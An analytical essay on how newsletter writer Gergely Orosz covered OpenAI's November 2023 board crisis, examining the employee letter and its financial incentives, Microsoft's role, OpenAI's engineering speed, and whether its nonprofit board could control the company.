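# Gergely Orosz's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

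## The five days at OpenAI and what Orosz published

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, covered the crisis in an issue titled "What is OpenAI, Really?" (the November article) and came back to it several times over the next six months.

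Orosz was an engineer and then an engineering manager at Uber before writing full time. In *The Pragmatic Engineer Newsletter in 2023*, Orosz (2023) lists Microsoft, Skype and Skyscanner among his other employers and dates the newsletter's first issue to August 2021. He normally publishes a long article on Tuesdays and The Pulse, an industry news series called The Scoop until July 2023, on Thursdays. He writes for engineers and their managers, usually about topics such as hiring, outages and how particular companies build their software, so a boardroom fight at a nonprofit was outside his usual subjects.

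### OpenAI's structure in 2023

The board's power over Altman came from an odd corporate structure, which OpenAI had built in two stages. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in late 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In the founding announcement, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*, they promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to Fortune (2023), they intended it as a counterweight to Google and started with $1 billion in commitments. That was not enough for what they wanted to build, so they looked for private money.

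A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary that could take money from outside investors and give employees a stake. It was called a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much anyone could take out. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their original stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became by far the largest backer. The Independent put the total from Microsoft and other big technology companies at more than $13 billion.

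That money did not buy a seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors governed the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive, and their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as generally capable as people, benefits everyone. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, and a board that dismisses a successful chief executive against the wishes of the big investors can expect to be replaced. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out. The November crisis tested this arrangement, called nonprofit control.

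In November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, so the decision was formally settled once Sutskever sided with the three outsiders.

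OpenAI employees held profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. A PPU was a claim on part of the company's future profits, but OpenAI was losing money, so there were no profits to pay out yet. PPUs gave employees no say in who ran the company. Employees could not sell them on a stock exchange, but they could wait for a tender offer, in which investors set a price and buy holdings from employees and other existing holders. The money from such a sale goes to the sellers, not to the company.

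One of these sales was under way when the board acted. Fortune (2023) reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, about two weeks after the firing, and nobody had yet wired the money. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that the units were worth $10 million or more to key employees.

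### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November, the directors announced that they had removed Altman as chief executive. In their statement, which the anonymous website *What's Sam's fault, man?* reproduces, they referred to a "deliberative review process" and said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Most of the staff found out when the public did. Microsoft's executives had one minute's notice, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the news site Axios.

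Microsoft at first said only that it stood by its partnership with OpenAI. On Saturday 18 November, it joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return, according to Fortune.

Talks ran through the weekend and failed. On the evening of Sunday 19 November, EM360Tech recounted, the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, formerly of the video-streaming company Twitch. He was the second interim chief executive in three days.

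**Monday 20 November.** Around midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team. The news briefings in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) include one on his announcement, posted at 12:17 a.m., and one on a letter from OpenAI staff, posted at 6:49 a.m. The staff wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of them had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier, was among them.

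By Tuesday 21 November, Nadella was giving television interviews. As The Decoder (2023) summarized them, he left it to OpenAI's management and employees to decide where they would work, but said that Microsoft wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed. Late that night, the board agreed to take Altman back. Time counted three changes of chief executive in five days.

**Wednesday 22 November.** Most accounts give this date for Altman's return because it was already Wednesday on the American east coast and in Europe when OpenAI announced it. The announcement was of an agreement in principle, with a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Brockman also returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat. The new directors were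 also to commission an independent investigation of the firing, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* warned at the time that nobody had guaranteed to publish the results. The Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos* (2023), which reported the return, described the firing as still largely unexplained.

### What Orosz published

Orosz published his first piece on Tuesday 14 November, three days before the board fired Altman. In *Inside OpenAI*, Orosz (2023) interviewed Evan Morikawa, who managed about half of the 130 engineers building ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, about how they ship new features so quickly. This was original reporting, and according to Orosz, OpenAI had never before discussed its engineering practices in public. But the piece runs as questions and answers, so readers got a manager's description of his own employer.

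The November article was by far most likely published on Thursday 23 November, the day after Altman's return. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Sitemap* lists it, without an issue number, between The Pulse #70 and The Pulse #71. The article treats Altman's return as done, and *The Pulse #71* (Orosz, 2023) came out on Thursday 30 November, so the article must have appeared between 22 and 29 November. The only piece listed between the article and #71 is a holiday gift guide, which would have filled the usual Tuesday slot on the 28th. The 23 November date would also explain why the newsletter's later index (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) files the article under The Pulse, as Orosz seems to have given that week's whole news slot to OpenAI.

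Orosz seems to have wavered over the framing. One version of his Pragmatic Engineer headline was *Five Days of Chaos at OpenAI*, with a subtitle in which he wrote that the tensions likely stemmed from a change to the nonprofit's charter years earlier. In the subtitle to the version he kept, he raised the "bigger question" of what OpenAI is. Both versions focus on the organization's history and makeup rather than that week's dispute.

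One commenter at The Pragmatic Engineer thanked Orosz for raising matters that other publications had passed over, such as Altman "not passing a sniff test". Another took up his question about why staff who had joined a nonprofit with a mission were content to follow Altman to Microsoft. A third asked whether Altman, who held no equity, might hold PPUs instead. Orosz replied that "what we know is what Sam said in congress" and that it would be strange if Altman had none. He added that having to second-guess this was what he meant when he said something was off.

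That reply is typical of Orosz's method, in which he takes a fact from public testimony and points out that it fits poorly with everything else. In friendly comments, two readers called the November article a recap or an analysis, one said it held "more speculation than you often do", and another noted how many gaps Orosz had had to fill by inference. Orosz thanked the reader who mentioned speculation and did not dispute the point. Neither his replies nor his later comments on the crisis show any sign that he had a source inside OpenAI during the five days. The article is best read as commentary on public facts by someone who happened to have just interviewed one of the company's engineering managers. The news reports are a better source for what happened on which day.

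The November article reached more people than Orosz's work usually did at the time. He first published it for paying subscribers, then opened it to everyone "as a one-off" after several of them asked for a version they could share.

He covered Altman's return in The Pulse #71 a week later. The next day, 1 December, Changelog released *The state of the 2023 tech market* (2023), a long podcast conversation with him about hiring and AI that includes seven or eight minutes on what the hosts called the OpenAI fiasco. Orosz said he was at first "just following along", like everyone else, and had assumed that Altman was finished. He looked for precedents but found none that fitted, because Uber was struggling when Travis Kalanick lost his post and Apple was not doing especially well when it parted with Steve Jobs, whereas OpenAI was thriving.

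The Changelog conversation was unscripted, so Orosz's wording may be loose. He said OpenAI was about to close an "86 billion round", which sounds as if the company was raising $86 billion. That figure was the valuation in the tender offer, and the cash would have gone to employees and other holders.

Orosz's year-end review, *The Pragmatic Engineer in 2023* (Orosz, 2023), has a short entry on the affair under November. It lists four things he still did not know: why the board had really fired Altman, how the chief executive of arguably the most important AI company could have no ownership in it, how much influence Microsoft had, and, most important to Orosz, whether OpenAI was fundamentally a nonprofit or "a profit-seeking, Silicon Valley business". He had raised the last question in the title of his November article, and a month later he still had no answer. Elsewhere in the review, he explained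 that he now went to chief technology officers and current engineers for his articles on engineering culture, because former employees' memories go out of date. The Morikawa interview meets that standard, but he never had sources of that kind for his writing on the boardroom.

In the last of these texts, *The Pulse #94* of 23 May 2024, Orosz (2024) wrote of an "ethics crisis" at OpenAI and of déjà vu. Two allegations had come up within days of each other. One concerned contract terms that allowed OpenAI to take back stock that departing employees had already earned, and the other a ChatGPT demonstration voice that sounded very much like the actor Scarlett Johansson. The news site Vox had brought the first to light and Johansson herself the second, so this too was commentary. Altman denied having known about the stock terms or the likeness, and Orosz's own contribution was to set those denials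 beside the reason the board had given for firing Altman six months before.

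## The employee letter and the threat to leave for Microsoft

The staff addressed their letter to the board and spent much of it criticising the board's behaviour. TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign* quotes their statement that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The staff also wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had put the company's work at risk. The Decoder highlighted their complaints that the board had still not clearly explained the firing and had conceded that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission.

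The signers demanded that Altman and Brockman return and that every current director resign, including Sutskever, who had signed the letter himself. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for two independent directors, Bret Taylor and former US congressman Will Hurd. Taylor joined the board that week, but Hurd did not.

The signers backed their threat to leave for Microsoft by writing that the company had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. This let employees threaten to quit without much fear of unemployment, but the jobs were less certain than the assurance suggested. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reported on the same Monday that Altman had not finalized his own move to Microsoft and that he and Brockman would still return to OpenAI if the remaining directors stepped down.

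### How many signed

The number of signatures on the letter rose quickly on 20 November. The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early total of 505, which Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) repeated. Two employees, Lilian Weng and Will Depue, posted updates that The Decoder reported. AIPressRoom's *95 Percent of OpenAI Employees Threaten to Follow Sam Altman* and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave higher totals. The percentages below assume a staff of 770, the usual figure in the reports, although Swisher's post gave 700.

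| Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| about 650 | 84% | The Decoder |
| more than 700 | at least 91% | Engadget |
| 730 | 95% | The Decoder |
| 738 | 96% | AIPressRoom |
| 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman, speaking at Davos in January 2024, recalled the share as 97 or 98 percent, which fits the last row.

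Orosz's figure of "almost 95%", which he gave Changelog, was about right. It matches the count of 730 and was, if anything, a little low by the end of the day. His description of what the signers had committed to is more doubtful. In his year-end review, he wrote that they had made it clear they "were ready to quit" and become Microsoft employees. The signers had said only that they "may" quit, as *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported at the time. But they also wrote that they would act imminently if the board did not give in, which sounds a lot like readiness. Altman went further than Orosz at Davos, where he recalled the message as "We're all going to resign and go somewhere else".

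Orosz mistook the employees' bargaining position for a settled plan. The letter was not binding, so an employee could sign it on Monday and still be working at OpenAI in December, whatever the board did.

### Why they signed

Orosz read the letter in two different ways within about a week. On the podcast he praised the staff for uniting behind a cause and a leader, and called this "a great sign for any company". He seems to have been less admiring in the November article, judging by a reader's response at The Pragmatic Engineer to his question about staff following Altman to Microsoft.

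Both readings could be right, because one is about how many people signed and the other is about why. A signature shows that someone preferred signing to not signing on a day when colleagues and bosses could see who had signed. An employee might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, belief in the mission, distrust of the board, concern for their money or a wish not to stand out, and we can't tell which from the signature. By the end of Monday only 23 people had not signed, and if Altman came back he could easily work out who they were.

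Some of the employees' loyalty to Altman was clearly real. OpenAI had hired Chelsea Voss in 2019 as an engineer on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. On 21 November, Voss (2023) wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". Her praise is stronger evidence than a salesperson's would be, because people in alignment had the most reason to sympathize with a cautious board. But she wrote this publicly during the talks, when any praise for Altman also put pressure on the directors.

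Loyalty to Altman or confidence in him does not easily explain why two of the most prominent signers, Murati and Sutskever, backed the letter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati had told directors she doubted Altman's leadership, and that she, Sutskever and Toner had begun to document his conduct. Yet Fortune reported that Murati's name came first on the letter, with Sutskever's close behind.

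The unity that impressed Orosz did not last long. In *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) wrote that OpenAI had been "a model of unity" six months earlier but had since become divided. Her article appeared on 23 May 2024, the same day as Orosz's issue on the company's "ethics crisis".

The signers accused the board of undermining the mission, while the board thought the mission might survive the company's destruction. They evidently meant different things by "mission". Moving the team to Microsoft would have saved most of what mattered if the mission was to build AGI well with this particular team, even though Microsoft answers to its shareholders, but it would have ended the mission if that meant keeping AGI under a nonprofit's control.

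Orosz came close to this point when the same reader asked whether he trusted OpenAI to keep working for humanity's benefit. He replied that the statement "feels very vague to me" and that different people would interpret it differently. This partly answers his question about Microsoft, since an engineer could sincerely believe in such a vague mission and still leave for Microsoft. This vagueness also makes the mission a weak explanation of the letter, because almost any choice would have been compatible with it.

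The directors had given the staff plenty of reasons to distrust them, and even an employee who did not like Altman could conclude that they should not be running the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Even Emmett Shear, the board's own choice as interim chief executive, did not give the reason for the firing, though The Decoder reported his statement that it had nothing to do with a "specific dispute" over AI safety.

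Distrust of the board alone explains the outcome less well, though. The signers had demanded that all the directors resign, but the staff went back to work even though D'Angelo stayed. Altman's return seems to have mattered more to most of them than replacing the whole board.

The Information reported that investors in the pending tender offer planned to buy up to $1 billion of holdings, and possibly more. On the podcast, Orosz called this a "round", which obscures its connection to the letter. If the sale had failed, many of the signers would have lost a payout they expected within weeks, whereas a failed funding round leaves the company with less to spend.

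The firing put the sale in doubt almost immediately. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected no sale, or one at a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again, as OpenAI staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. After Altman was reinstated, the sale was again on track to close in December.

A rough example shows how much could be at stake for one person. Suppose an employee held profit participation units worth $10 million at the $86 billion valuation, which is in line with the SemiAnalysis estimate for key staff. Tangermann, in *Why Does It Suddenly Feel Like OpenAI Is Melting Down Into Disaster?*, puts OpenAI's valuation in January 2023 at $29 billion. If the value of the units rose in proportion, the same holding was worth about $3.4 million in January:

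$10 million × 29 ÷ 86 ≈ $3.4 million

The other $6.6 million was less than a year old and existed only on paper. The calculation is rough because the units were claims on capped future profits, and their value may not have tracked the company's valuation exactly. The employee probably could not have sold the whole holding. A hundred people selling $10 million each would have used up the $1 billion. Split equally among 770 employees, the $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each, and former employees and investors also wanted to sell.

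Microsoft might have compensated employees for the loss. SemiAnalysis, which assumed the staff would leave, called the units "now worthless" and guessed that Microsoft would replace them with its own shares, paid out over several years. Even if that generous guess was right, employees would have given up cash in December for stock they could earn only by staying.

Signing was therefore an easy decision for anyone who cared only about the money. If the board gave in, the sale would go ahead. If it didn't, and most of the staff left, the units would be a claim on the profits of an empty company, and signing would have left the employee no worse off. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarizes Business Insider's reporting, in which one employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive but pointed out that staff stood to lose equity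 worth "millions and millions of dollars".

Altman drew the opposite lesson. He said at Davos that leaving "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth, and that it was quite unusual for people to do that. He was right about what leaving would have cost them. But nobody had lost equity by signing, and getting him back was the best available way to protect it, so the letter is evidence of sacrifice only if the staff really meant to leave.

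Leaving might have cost the signers more than Altman mentioned. According to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the stock terms that Orosz called "predatory" in May 2024 applied to leavers who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. At least one employee was willing to accept that loss on principle. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, resigned in spring 2024, prepared to forfeit equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he resigned months after the crisis, his case is limited evidence about the signers as a group, but it is a reason not to attribute their choices to money alone.

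### Whether they would have gone

The best-known evidence that the threat was a bluff comes from the same Business Insider reporting. A former employee still in touch with the staff called it "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee described Microsoft as "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology companies, and many were relieved that they didn't have to move there. Yet insiders also said that the staff had been ready to leave, but for other AI startups. If so, they were bluffing more about joining Microsoft than about quitting.

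These are the views of a few anonymous people two weeks after their side had won, and the one who used the word "bluff" no longer worked at OpenAI. Better testimony was hard to get because the exit agreement that Piper described also barred former employees for life from criticizing the company. Anyone who had signed the letter reluctantly and later left therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet.

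Orosz said on the podcast that, as far as he knew, nobody had accepted Salesforce's offer of a job at the same pay. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had invited OpenAI staff to send him their CVs directly, according to Fortune. Orosz took the lack of takers as a sign of solidarity, but a bluff would explain it just as well. While Altman might still return, an employee who waited kept a chance at the tender offer, and a matching salary would not replace units already earned. Orosz wondered whether Microsoft's offer to hire everyone had been "more of a tactic". He did not ask the same about the letter, though the staff's threat depended on that offer.

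Brockman's later recollections support the idea that people were prepared to leave, though not necessarily for Microsoft. According to court coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he expected right after he quit to start a new AI company with Altman. Several colleagues who resigned alongside him began planning it, and a startup inside Microsoft became another option after Nadella called. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, he remembers people "just streaming out of the office". Employees cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and packed into backyards around the Bay Area for speeches about what to do. Brockman is not a neutral witness, since the signers were demanding his return as well as Altman's. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he blamed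 interpersonal tensions that the company had not dealt with early enough. That account leaves open how many people would have followed him.

The strongest evidence that staff would have left is that some resigned before the letter existed. Brockman resigned within hours of the firing, and The Information reported that three senior researchers followed him. All four resigned more than two days before Nadella announced any jobs at Microsoft. So some of the staff would certainly have left. We can only guess how many of the other 700 or so would have joined them, but OpenAI would probably have lost much of its senior technical staff to Microsoft, rival startups and whatever Altman did next. The directors could only find out how many people meant the threat by refusing to give in, and if most of them did mean it, there would have been little of the company left to govern.

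## What the crisis put at risk: engineering speed, Microsoft's supply and OpenAI's lead

Orosz knew more than most outsiders about what a walkout would have broken up, because Morikawa had just explained to him in an interview how OpenAI worked. Morikawa's engineers belonged to Applied, the part of OpenAI that turns research models into products. Orosz listed new ChatGPT releases in almost every month of 2023, including GPT-4 in March, web browsing in May and voice in September. In a Bluesky post on the day the interview came out, Orosz (2023) wrote that the ChatGPT group seemed to "execute faster than what should be possible".

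### How the engineers moved so fast

When Morikawa became a manager in January 2021, his team had about six people. By November 2023 it had 130 engineers, and all of Applied, including product managers and designers, had about 150 people. Groups that grow this quickly tend to slow down because more people have to agree before anything changes.

Applied got around this by treating ChatGPT as a separate startup. In the summer of 2022, Applied's 30 or so engineers were still one team, and all their products shared the same code and servers. To build what became ChatGPT, a few of them moved into a room with some designers, researchers and Greg Brockman. They started with an empty code repository and their own cluster of machines, presumably so they could try things without breaking the older products. Everyone worked on site, and the managers rearranged the seating so the team could sit together.

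Including researchers on the team mattered as much as working in the same room. Morikawa gave the example of a request for more concise answers, which sounds like an ordinary product feature but may require further training of the model. If researchers train a model and then hand it over, every such request has to go back to another department. ChatGPT's researchers belonged to the product team and ran their own experiments on the product. Morikawa credited this arrangement for the quick release of browsing, code execution and plugins, all of which began as research ideas.

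Orosz added on the podcast that OpenAI hired very senior engineers, many with at least ten years' experience on large systems, who "just knew what to build". He also told Changelog that OpenAI would never have been so successful if its people had not worked in one place. That is a lot to conclude from one company, and Morikawa had described the seating of only one small team. Sharing an office was only part of one of the six reasons Morikawa gave for OpenAI's speed. Orosz also said that OpenAI had apparently built ChatGPT in a few weeks, but Morikawa said development started in the summer before the November launch.

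If the team had scattered, OpenAI would have kept its code and trained models but lost the people who knew how to run them. The shortage of GPUs, the chips that run the models, made that knowledge unusually valuable. Orosz mentioned the shortage on the podcast and said he hoped to write about it, which he did in *Scaling ChatGPT*, again with Morikawa.

ChatGPT generates its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. By Morikawa's rough count, the 100th token takes about 10,000 operations and the 1,000th about a million. Engineers avoid most of this work by keeping the results for earlier tokens in the GPU's memory. But the model takes up most of that memory, so the system has to drop the saved results for idle conversations. When a user returns to one of those conversations, the GPU must process all of it again.

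The engineers also had to choose how many requests to run through a GPU at once. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,980 trillion multiplications a second, but in that second it can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes from memory:

1,980 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 591 multiplications per byte

A chip that does fewer than 591 multiplications for each byte it fetches is wasting some of its capacity. It has to fetch roughly the whole model each time, no matter how many requests are waiting, so a larger batch lets it do more multiplications per fetch. If the batch is too large, other parts of the system become the bottleneck. The usual measure of GPU use misled the team because it showed only whether the chip was doing any work at all. They eventually found that they should track batch size and the memory used by stored conversations instead.

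Most companies can rent more machines when demand rises, but Morikawa said there were no more GPUs to buy or rent, so OpenAI could serve more people only by getting more out of the GPUs it had. New engineers could have learned how to do this, but probably not quickly while also keeping ChatGPT running for 100 million people each week.

SemiAnalysis estimated the delay to the team's work. If the core team moved to Microsoft and could use OpenAI's training data and code, it would lose little time. Without that access, it would lose four to six months. A new startup would lose more than a year, since it would have to rebuild GPT-4 and would struggle to find enough GPUs. These were quick guesses made on a chaotic Monday, and they assume that the team stayed together. Engineers spread across Microsoft, Google and several startups would have taken longer to recover, and might never have done so.

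### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft's behavior surprised Orosz more than anything else in the crisis. Satya Nadella seemed to him to be "the spokesperson for Open AI", a far smaller company than Microsoft, and Orosz concluded that OpenAI must be incredibly important to Microsoft. He was even more surprised that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to stay independent. He assumed this was "because of the scrutiny" but did not say whose.

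Much of this is easier to check now that emails, texts and testimony have come out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission. Orosz was right about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to the technology site GeekWire. He was already uneasy about this in April 2022, when he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early personal computer business, in which IBM was once the senior partner.

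Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI also explains why Nadella acted as a spokesman. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Windows and Office, so he had customers to calm. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that he tried to assure them their services would continue.

While Altman was negotiating his return, he privately asked Nadella about possible new directors, and Nadella objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. Nadella testified that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI, and that the board could have ignored his advice. Orosz had asked in his year-end review how much influence Microsoft really had. For a company with no board seat, it evidently had a good deal of influence over who joined the board, but it had none over the firing. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati called Microsoft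 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. That was more notice than the one minute reported at the time, but it hardly amounted to consultation.

Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, saw Microsoft's interests very differently from Orosz. Its article *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published just after Nadella announced that Altman was joining Microsoft, called the move "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Microsoft already had a permanent licence to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI, and would now get the people who could use it. The article said one could argue that Microsoft had just bought OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust suit.

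The logic is good, since hiring the team would certainly have ended Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. But Nadella said in a deposition that this "was definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for the team to go to a competitor. He had some reason to play down his interest in OpenAI's staff, because Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to betray the nonprofit. Still, Microsoft estimated that matching the staff's pay and the equity they had yet to earn would cost roughly $25 billion, which is a good reason to prefer the existing arrangement.

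Orosz suspected that the hiring offer was a tactic, and he was only partly right. Microsoft was ready to go through with it, since its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary by the Saturday evening. But the offer also worked as a tactic, whatever Nadella intended. According to California Insider, Helen Toner testified that it made the employees' threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

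Orosz's guess about scrutiny is harder to settle. If he meant scrutiny by competition regulators, it came within a week of the podcast. On 8 December 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on whether the partnership might count as a merger (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The law firm Macfarlanes links the inquiry to Altman's reappointment and to suggestions that Microsoft had played an important part in it. So OpenAI's independence did not spare Microsoft an investigation, though it may have helped with the result. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no merger to investigate, because Microsoft had not moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. That conclusion would have been harder to reach if most of OpenAI's staff had been working for Microsoft.

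None of this shows what Nadella was thinking in November 2023. In the reported testimony, he talked about competitors and customers and did not mention regulators, although a defendant in a lawsuit would have little reason to. Orosz's guess is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

The two companies have since amended their partnership so that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

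### Orosz's forecasts

On the podcast, when a host suggested that OpenAI's pace was "not sustainable", Orosz agreed and said the company would have to either slow down to become stable or keep rushing and remain "extremely unstable". He expected rivals to catch up. He thought Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who wanted to give safety more priority, was already benefiting because it looked steadier.

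Still, Orosz called moving fast "the right strategy for a Silicon Valley company" that wanted to maximize its value for employees and shareholders. He also told a reader at The Pragmatic Engineer that OpenAI had to move faster than its competitors to stay the leader, which left it little room to slow down for anyone's benefit. He seems to have doubted that OpenAI could be stable and also stay ahead.

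The instability did come, at least among OpenAI's leaders. Siegler recounts that Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 after eight and a half years and started a new company, and that Brockman went on sabbatical. Sutskever's exit is easier to connect with the crisis, because he had voted to remove Sam Altman, who was now his boss again. The connection to Brockman's sabbatical is more doubtful. He came back, and in September 2026 Stratechery described him as the face of Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

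Other departures had more to do with growth. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote when he left that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly" and that he did not leave because of personal drama, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*. His account supports Orosz's worry about speed, but OpenAI would have grown just as fast if the board had never fired anyone.

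It is less clear whether OpenAI slowed down as Orosz had predicted. A year after the podcast, in *The Pulse #118*, Orosz (2024) called OpenAI "the leading AI company" and said it had come "back roaring" after months with few releases. The new products were the video generator Sora and o1 pro, a model that cost $200 a month. The quiet months may have been the predicted slowdown, but in his summary he did not connect them with the crisis, and a gap between releases may only mean that the next models took a long time to finish.

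In May 2025 The Pragmatic Engineer ran another article on how OpenAI "keep shipping so rapidly", much the same question Orosz had put to Morikawa in 2023. GPUs were no longer the one major bottleneck, and the company was now "everything constrained". Orosz's forecast that the pace was unsustainable is hard to prove wrong, because he never said how long it could last. But it would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI would soon have to slow down.

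His view that speed was the right commercial strategy looks better. He said everyone expected OpenAI to become a trillion-dollar company, and according to People Matters, its valuation had passed $850 billion by May 2026, about ten times the $86 billion in the tender offer. There is no way to check whether a slower OpenAI would also have done well.

Orosz had forecast that rivals would catch up with OpenAI, but about a year later, in December 2024, he still called it the leader. He had set no date for this forecast either, so it may still prove correct.

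Other commentators' predictions were less accurate, partly because they wrote earlier. On 18 November 2023, the day after the firing, *The End of OpenAI Hegemony* (Latent.Space, 2023) predicted a new landscape for AI engineers. A note added later said most of the analysis was invalid because OpenAI was "so back". On 20 November, Stratechery wrote that Anthropic looked "increasingly tenuous as a standalone entity", since it would have to compete with Microsoft's money and OpenAI's team combined. Orosz spoke after Altman was back, so he did not have to guess who would employ the engineers.

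Orosz also offered little to connect Anthropic's prospects with the crisis. He expected rivals to catch up because they had the same kind of people using the same approaches, which was already true before the crisis. As evidence that Anthropic was gaining from the turmoil, he cited seeing more people share examples from Claude on social media. He named no customers who switched suppliers or researchers who changed employers because of the five-day crisis, which would have been better evidence.

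## Whether a nonprofit board could control OpenAI

Orosz had called speed the right strategy for a Silicon Valley company, but he was not sure that OpenAI was one. In his year-end review, the question that mattered most to him was whether OpenAI was fundamentally a nonprofit or a profit-seeking business. It was both on paper, and the practical question was whether the directors or the people with money in the company would prevail when they disagreed.

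### What changed years earlier

In the subtitle he dropped at The Pragmatic Engineer, Orosz wrote that the tensions "likely started years ago, when their non-profit charter changed". He could have meant several things. OpenAI has a 2018 statement of principles called the Charter, but that was a new document rather than a revision. Lawyers also call a corporation's founding document its charter, and OpenAI could have amended that.

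He most likely meant the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Two readers' comments on the November article fit this reading best, because both are about money, which came in with the subsidiary. One reader concluded that mixing for-profit and nonprofit work is corrupt. The other doubted that a company racing to stay ahead could remain "free from financial obligations", as OpenAI had promised at its founding.

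If that is what he meant, "charter" was the wrong word. Under the terms that Stratechery quotes, the subsidiary's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. So the mission still came first in 2019, but investors and employees now had a financial reason to resist it. Before then, nobody held a stake that would lose value if OpenAI slowed down.

Orosz was right to look back several years, but distrust of Altman began before OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary. In September 2017, the founders were arguing about who would control a possible for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not trusted his judgment during the talks and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the exchange from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever voted to fire Altman six years after the exchange.

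### Why Orosz did not expect restraint from within

Orosz's main argument about control is in his reply to the reader who asked whether he trusted OpenAI to keep working for humanity's benefit. It has four steps:

1. To stay the leader, OpenAI has to move faster than its competitors.
2. A company moving that fast can't carefully consider whether it would be better to slow down.
3. If slowing down ever were better for humanity, OpenAI would therefore be unlikely to do it on its own.
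4. Restraint is far more likely to come from regulation that applies to every company.

He added that OpenAI was lobbying for regulation of this kind. Another Pragmatic Engineer reader was also sceptical of self-regulation, and had been shocked to learn from the Morikawa interview that OpenAI often chose whichever option would get it to AGI sooner.

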